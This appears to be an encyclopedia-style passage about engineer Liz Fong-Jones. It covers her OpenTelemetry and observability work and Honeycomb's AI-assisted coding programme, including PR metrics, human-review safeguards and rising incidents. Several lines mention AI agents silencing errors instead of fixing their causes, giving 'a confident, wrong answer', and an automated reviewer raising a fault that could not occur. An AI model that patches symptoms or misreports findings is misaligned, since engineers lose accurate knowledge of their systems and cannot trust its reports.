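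Honeycomb's customers can also send this data to its competitors, so the company was making it easier for them to leave. It most likely did so because, as a small newcomer, it had few customers to lose and many to win from larger rivals. With a shared standard, it also didn't have to write and maintain its own collection code for every programming language. Honeycomb could then compete on what engineers do with the data, where it thought it was strongest.

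Fong-Jones joined OpenTelemetry's Governance Committee in 2019 for a one-year term and stood for re-election in 2020. The project's members file lists her as a committee member until October 2022. Other candidates in 2020 came from Amazon, Datadog, Dynatrace, Google and New Relic, so Honeycomb shared control of the standard with much bigger companies.

A separate Technical Committee maintains the specifications, so her seat doesn't mean she designed the standard. By 2020, though, she had written the exporters that send data from Go and Python programs to Honeycomb, worked on the Collector (a program that receives and forwards telemetry), and become an approver of changes to the project's Go software. She also co-hosted a livestream about the project every two weeks.

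### Production excellence and *Observability Engineering*

In her "production excellence" talks, which she began giving in 2019, Fong-Jones warns companies against relying on new tools to solve their problems. She argues that a company that buys an automatic release system without changing how its people work will release bad software faster. If it buys a paging service and puts every developer on call, the developers will burn out as operators did before them. This is unusual advice from someone whose employer sells tools, although she thinks tools help once a team has fixed its culture.

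She asks teams to decide when a system is "too broken", be able to debug it when it is, work together across departments, and remove complexity they don't need. She compares the system to a lawn, which can have a few brown blades and still be fit for a dog to play on. Salespeople, product managers and customer support staff should help set the limit, because they know what users will put up with.

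However, an average can hide unfair treatment of one group. Fong-Jones says she would treat it as an outage if a lender's system systematically refused people from one postcode, even if it worked well for everyone else. Early in her time at Google, she also worked to fix products that failed marginalised groups.

She says SLOs are "only really half of this picture" because a team also has to debug failures it has never seen. If the team fixes the cause of each outage, the next one should be new. Her hypothetical example is an online wine seller whose age check fails only in certain US states and in one version of one program.

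*Observability Engineering*, which she wrote with Majors and George Miranda, turns this into a general argument. The book calls a system observable if engineers can explain any state it gets into, even one they have never seen, without adding new code. It argues that totals and averages can't support this. A metric might record that 300 requests failed in a minute, but nobody can tell from that total which customers were affected.

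Counting every combination of customer, region and request type separately would be very expensive in most metrics systems. The book therefore recommends storing one wide event per request, with all its fields, and calculating totals only when someone runs a query. Honeycomb's product works the same way, so the book is an argument from an interested party.

The first edition came out in May 2022 and the second in July 2026, with contributions from Austin Parker. On her website, lizthegrey, Fong-Jones calls the second nearly a full rewrite that covers OpenTelemetry and observability for AI systems, and Honeycomb advertises 27 new chapters on its *Meet the leadership team* page.

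### Observability and monitoring

Many experienced engineers suspected that observability was monitoring under a new name. Steve McGhee, a Google reliability advocate who co-hosts The Prodcast, half-jokingly told Fong-Jones that he had been doing monitoring for a long time and now the "new cool kids" were telling him that he was wrong and old. The objection is serious, because engineers searched detailed logs long before Honeycomb existed and Google had traced requests internally for years. A company that presents these practices as a new discipline may mainly be creating a market for itself.

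Fong-Jones answered that monitoring began as a way to learn that a system was broken, and that charts and logs were enough while systems were simple. Once a request passed through many programs, engineers needed to ask questions they hadn't planned for. Honeycomb borrowed the word "observability" from control theory to describe this. In her view, the company popularised the word so well that competitors did the same relabelling, applying it to their older monitoring products.

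Over the previous year or so, she and Majors had also "thrown up the white flag" and accepted that monitoring is a degree of observability, though not the highest. They now distinguished "observability 1.0", which relies on metrics and logs, from "2.0", in which engineers analyse detailed events on demand. The numbering still favours Honeycomb, which sells observability 2.0 tools.

Her concession is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that observability differs in kind from monitoring, and Honeycomb's own history supports the weaker version. Its SLO product didn't fully catch on until it had alerts, which are a form of monitoring, and the company added metrics to its product in 2021. Observability and monitoring do differ technically, because engineers can calculate totals from detailed events but can't recover the events from the totals. This difference has limits in practice, since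 Honeycomb offers a sampling tool that lets customers keep only some of their events, and engineers can't examine a request that the tool discarded.

The objection is right about the word "observability" but only partly about the practice. A product with that label may be little more than a set of dashboards, so a buyer would learn more from asking whether engineers can search individual requests by any field than from the label.

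### The employee board seat and the field CTO post

Honeycomb has had an employee representative on its board since January 2022, the kind of seat that Fong-Jones had demanded at Google. *Honeycomb Adds Employee Representative to Board of Directors* (Majors, 2021) announced that employees had elected Paul Osman, a staff engineer, for a one-year term with a full vote. Majors argued that employees are part-owners who deserve representation, and hoped that the seat would help with hiring. Osman was to act in the interests of the whole company, as other directors do, rather than only those of the staff.

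The seat began as a one-year experiment and continued beyond that year, but the way it was filled changed. Alyson van Hardenberg took over in July 2022 after Osman left, and the founders later nominated her for another term. Around the start of 2025 they picked Jess Nunn, a support manager, to succeed her, according to Honeycomb, which planned to decide in 2026 whether to continue. An employee chosen by the founders has a weaker claim to speak for the staff than one the staff elect.

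Majors doesn't mention Fong-Jones in the 2021 announcement. Majors praised Fong-Jones's advocacy of "structural representation" when appointing her field CTO in October 2022, but that isn't evidence that Fong-Jones brought about the seat.

Majors remained Honeycomb's chief technology officer. As field CTO, Fong-Jones was to work with executives at important existing customers and at prospective ones, whereas before she had mostly taught engineers. Majors credited her with leading the work on SLOs, OpenTelemetry and Graviton, and with helping to raise money. The announcement was bound to be generous, but Fisher's account and Fong-Jones's detailed reports of the Graviton tests support its main technical claims. She also continued to speak to engineers, and in 2024 gave conference talks on Arm processors and serverless queries.

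## Technical fellow: AI-assisted engineering at Honeycomb

In January 2026, Fong-Jones moved from field CTO to technical fellow. Her website, lizthegrey, summarizes the role as "Technical advocacy and observability innovation". Her main talk that year describes how Honeycomb's engineers handed much of their programming to AI.

She had been more cautious as field CTO. When a host of The Prodcast asked whether it was better to take people out of monitoring altogether, she agreed only for toil that always works the same way. For a team's own systems, she wanted AI to be a "friendly assistant", not the main driver. Engineers run a system using a mental model of how it behaves and how far they can push it, and they keep that model accurate by examining the system. If a machine examines it for them, they gradually lose track of the system's limits and can no longer tell what might go wrong. She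 compared this to the Boeing 737 MAX, where people thought the system was doing one thing and didn't really understand it.

Fong-Jones preferred AI that suggests questions. In May 2023 Honeycomb released Query Assistant, which Majors and Carter describe in *Observability in the Age of AI*. An engineer types a phrase such as "slow endpoints by status code" and gets a query to refine. Fong-Jones expected people to learn the query language from these examples and eventually write their own, which would be faster and more precise.

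By 2025 she was calling herself an AI skeptic turned "AI realist", in a talk that DevOpsDays lists as *AI is like Chocolate (and Observability is like Strawberries)*. She had just spent $713 on Anthropic's AI models to build a prototype of an SLO feature. According to Honeycomb's *Observability Day San Francisco*, she concluded that AI lets a team get more done but doesn't necessarily make the work faster, and that it still needs an expert's attention. She called AI without observability "a liability" because it produces code that nobody understands.

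### From 30 merges a day to 74

In August 2025 Honeycomb's founders asked every employee to try to double their productivity within a year. They took the idea from Intercom, a customer-service software company. Fong-Jones reported on the engineers' progress in *30 to 70 PRs a day* (2026), a talk she gave in Sydney and London, and then in two longer posts for Honeycomb.

A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a codebase, which engineers review and then merge or reject. On a peak weekday in early 2025, Honeycomb merged about 30 PRs into its main codebase. By April 2026, it was merging about 74. Merges not attributed to AI stayed at 25 to 30, so AI had some part in nearly all of the increase. Fong-Jones wrote in Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that the codebase had doubled to 1.94 million lines in sixteen and a half months. The previous doubling had taken nearly three years.

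Fong-Jones warns that the headline number is for the busiest days, usually Wednesdays, when Honeycomb holds no meetings. The average over all calendar days is about half as high. In a later count that excluded routine bots, the weekday average was 47.9 in April and 41.9 in June.

The attribution to AI is also uncertain. Most of Honeycomb's engineers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It normally adds a line to each change crediting Claude as co-author, but engineers can turn this off, and some merges delete the line. One of the heaviest users ran 22 sessions in 30 days without a single change attributed to AI. After correcting for such gaps, Fong-Jones estimated that AI had a part in at least 63% of PRs and 75% of new lines in the spring, and at least 82.6% of new lines in June. These figures don't show how much of the code AI wrote, because a PR counts if AI took part at any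 point in its history.

The undercount also weakens her claim that "humans didn't slow down to make room", since some of the 25 to 30 unattributed merges probably involved AI. Her weekly figures weaken it too, because changes with no sign of AI fell from about 120 a week before February 2026 to between 60 and 80 afterwards. AI-attributed changes rose from almost none to between 150 and 200 a week. So AI both replaced human work and added to it. Fong-Jones says she can't separate the two effects without a controlled experiment, which Honeycomb didn't run.

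Honeycomb reorganised at the same time. In mid-January it moved engineers to new projects that suited AI better, and it also hired engineers and invested in internal tools. Any of these changes could have raised the number of merges. Fong-Jones calls Honeycomb an outlier. She cites a study of roughly 400 companies by DX, a firm that measures developer productivity, in which a 65% rise in AI use came with only about 8% more pull requests.

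### From consulting AI to delegating

The biggest change came in February 2026. Between January and March, the number of Claude Code users at Honeycomb rose only from 59 to 64, but sessions per user rose from 21 to 70 a month, bringing the monthly total from about 1,240 to 4,480. Fong-Jones explains that engineers stopped supervising each step and began to delegate whole tasks.

She links the change to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, because sessions rose sharply the following week. Sonnet 4.6, a less powerful model released later that month, attracted 41 users at Honeycomb but produced only 35 of the changes they committed in March, compared with 232 for Opus. Intercom's engineers saw a similar jump in February, which Fong-Jones calls the cleanest natural experiment either company has. The comparison is good evidence that the new model triggered the change, but not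 of how much difference the model made, because both companies were also pressing their staff to use AI.

The gains were uneven. The median engineer merged about 45% more PRs than before February, while the highest weekly count by any one engineer rose from 6.4 to 12.3 times the old median. Fong-Jones writes that the lower end "barely moved". That's fair in absolute terms, but an engineer at the 25th percentile went from about 0.5 to 0.8 times the old median, a rise of roughly 60%.

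In April Honeycomb also began merging changes from an "autobot", an agent that writes code on its own after an engineer assigns it a task. People then review the code. The autobot accounted for 3 merges in April, 13 in May and 70 (8.4% of the total) in four weeks of June.

### The safeguards

Fong-Jones argues that AI amplifies a company's existing practices. If a team can't tell whether its changes work, AI will help it ship more changes that don't work. She credits Honeycomb's safeguards, many of which it had before AI, with keeping its systems running.

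Honeycomb releases new code hourly, 12 to 14 times a day. On a day with about 70 PRs, each release contains five or six, so engineers have few changes to check when something breaks. They can usually recover within the hour because the next release is soon. In her second post, Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*, Fong-Jones points out that frequent releases limit how long a bad change lasts but not how many customers it reaches.

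A feature flag is a switch that turns one change on or off without a new release. Engineers can show a risky change to a few customers first, then turn it off if it fails without affecting the rest of the release. Agents can also put their own changes behind flags.

If an engineer spends 60 minutes writing a change and the automated tests take 15, testing is a fifth of the total time. If AI writes the change in five minutes, the same tests are three quarters of the total. Honeycomb moved to a new testing system in late March 2026, and the time per run roughly halved while the number of runs doubled. Agents can read the results through the same command-line tool that people use, and fix their own failures.

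Honeycomb's teams record what they will and won't ship in a file called CLAUDE.md, which their AI agents read. They also write "skills", reusable instructions for particular tasks. If both the engineer directing the AI and the reviewer miss a fault, the team adds a rule to catch it next time. This process is much like a blameless postmortem, but Fong-Jones still holds people accountable for what they allow AI to ship. She also gives agents access to tickets, design documents and production telemetry, because a junior engineer would look at all of these before changing anything.

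Fong-Jones uses one of her own PRs as an example of a reviewer pushing back. She had used AI to write a complicated speed improvement, and her colleague Ian Wilkes objected through three rounds of review. An automated reviewer then reported a serious timing fault in the code, but Wilkes knew the fault was impossible because that part stored only directory names. They dropped the PR and merged a simpler one that she estimates had 80% of the benefit and 10% of the complexity. She admits that an argument between two senior engineers is the easy case, and that the real test is whether a junior engineer can block a principal engineer's change.

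Fong-Jones recommends labelling the data from running code with the PR and the agent session that produced it. An engineer who sees a fault on Wednesday can then trace it to a change released on Tuesday. She considers this more useful than measuring an agent's steps or cost, which don't show whether the change worked. Intercom used Honeycomb to set an SLO on the cost of each interaction with Fin, its customer-service agent. The SLO exposed wasteful requests that the finance department would otherwise have found a quarter later.

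Engineers also learn what their colleagues are changing through code review, and an automated reviewer can't do that for them. Honeycomb therefore used AI to build bots that notify engineers about releases and infrastructure changes that concern them.

### Reverts and incidents

Fong-Jones reports one to three reverts or reworks a day, which is roughly 1% to 4% of 70 changes. The same number would be 2% to 7% of the about 42 merges on an average June weekday. The daily count also doesn't include design mistakes that engineers discover months later.

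Honeycomb has had no spectacular AI-caused failure, such as a deleted database, which Fong-Jones credits to its defensive design. But incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. She concludes that incidents are growing about as fast as the number of changes. That roughly fits the comparison with 2024, but incidents rose by about two thirds between the two 2026 quarters, while she says the number of pull requests stayed roughly flat. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the delayed effects of earlier changes could explain the rise.

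She acknowledges that the extra incidents strain the teams handling them. Emily Nakashima, Honeycomb's senior vice-president of engineering, was equally frank about this in September. Honeycomb aims to keep incident work sustainable, but Majors and Nakashima (2026) write in *AI Norms & Values, Part 2 of 3* that this goal already needs a "course correction".

### Concessions and better measures

Fong-Jones concedes that many large, regulated companies won't be able to copy Honeycomb. Her example is a bank's engineering department, the kind of customer she used to advise at Google. In the talk she blames missing cultural conditions, and in the second post she says the barrier is unwillingness to change how people work, not regulation itself. Intercom offers some support for this, because it consulted its auditors before expanding AI approval of code changes, though a bank's regulators might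 be harder to satisfy.

She also acknowledges that AI makes quick fixes so easy that engineers may keep patching symptoms. For example, an agent could silence an error in five minutes when finding the cause would take a day. After twenty such patches, the cause would still be there, and engineers would have twenty more pieces of code to read and maintain.

For these reasons she would rather judge the work by how much of it engineers have to redo within six months, and by whether customers keep using new features and complete their tasks. She has not yet published results for either measure, and code from the February surge only reached six months in August. She is due to speak at QCon AI New York, a conference in Jersey City, New Jersey, on 16 December 2026 with Rebecca Murphey, Honeycomb's principal for AI operations. *Reflections on the 2x Initiative at Honeycomb* (Fong-Jones and Murphey,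 2026), their abstract, reports that the peak of about 74 has held steady since April but doesn't mention rework figures.

### Her colleagues' views and her own

Majors agrees in *AI Norms & Values, Part 1 of 3* that AI mainly amplifies what is already there. Her agreement adds little independent support, since both women work for a company that sells observability tools and benefits if customers believe AI makes those tools essential.

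As of July, Honeycomb did not let AI approve any changes without a human reviewer. At Intercom, AI had approved 19.2% of changes without one in April. Fong-Jones said Honeycomb's policy was deliberate because she wanted stronger safeguards first. Her colleague Nakashima's goal is for AI to review and merge at least 25% of PRs by the end of 2026, with fewer than 3% of changes failing. Another colleague, Majors, writes in Honeycomb's *AI Norms & Values, Part 3 of 3* (2026) that engineers must earn the right to merge code they haven't read.

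Fred Hebert, who calls himself one of Honeycomb's strongest dissenters on AI, describes a different approach in Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck*. His team was spending most of its time reviewing code, but in February it decided to review more, including the plan and the instructions given to the AI. Its pace didn't seem to drop, and people knew more about each other's work. The team later reserved the full procedure for occasional use. Hebert also found that some tests had become hard to maintain without AI. His team runs Honeycomb's Private Cloud product, and by October it had built automated reports and an AI tool to keep up with configuration changes from every other team, according to Honeycomb (2026).

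Fong-Jones has changed her mind about how closely people need to supervise AI while it writes code. In 2025 she stressed how much attention it needed, but a year later she reported on an agent that writes changes without supervision. She calls herself a "reformed skeptic" and credits the shift to better tools and better practices for using them.

Her view of operations has changed much less. In *AI Raises the Stakes for Observability Engineering*, a 2026 interview with Alan Shimel, she still leaves interpretation and decisions to people. She reports that AI sometimes finds the cause of an incident quickly, but can also lead engineers to pursue "a confident, wrong answer".

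Her warning on the podcast applies to Honeycomb's own engineers now that AI contributes to most of their new code. Frequent releases and feature flags limit the damage from a mistake, but they don't help engineers learn how the system works. Engineers learn that partly by reviewing each other's changes, and Honeycomb plans to let a quarter of changes through without human review.
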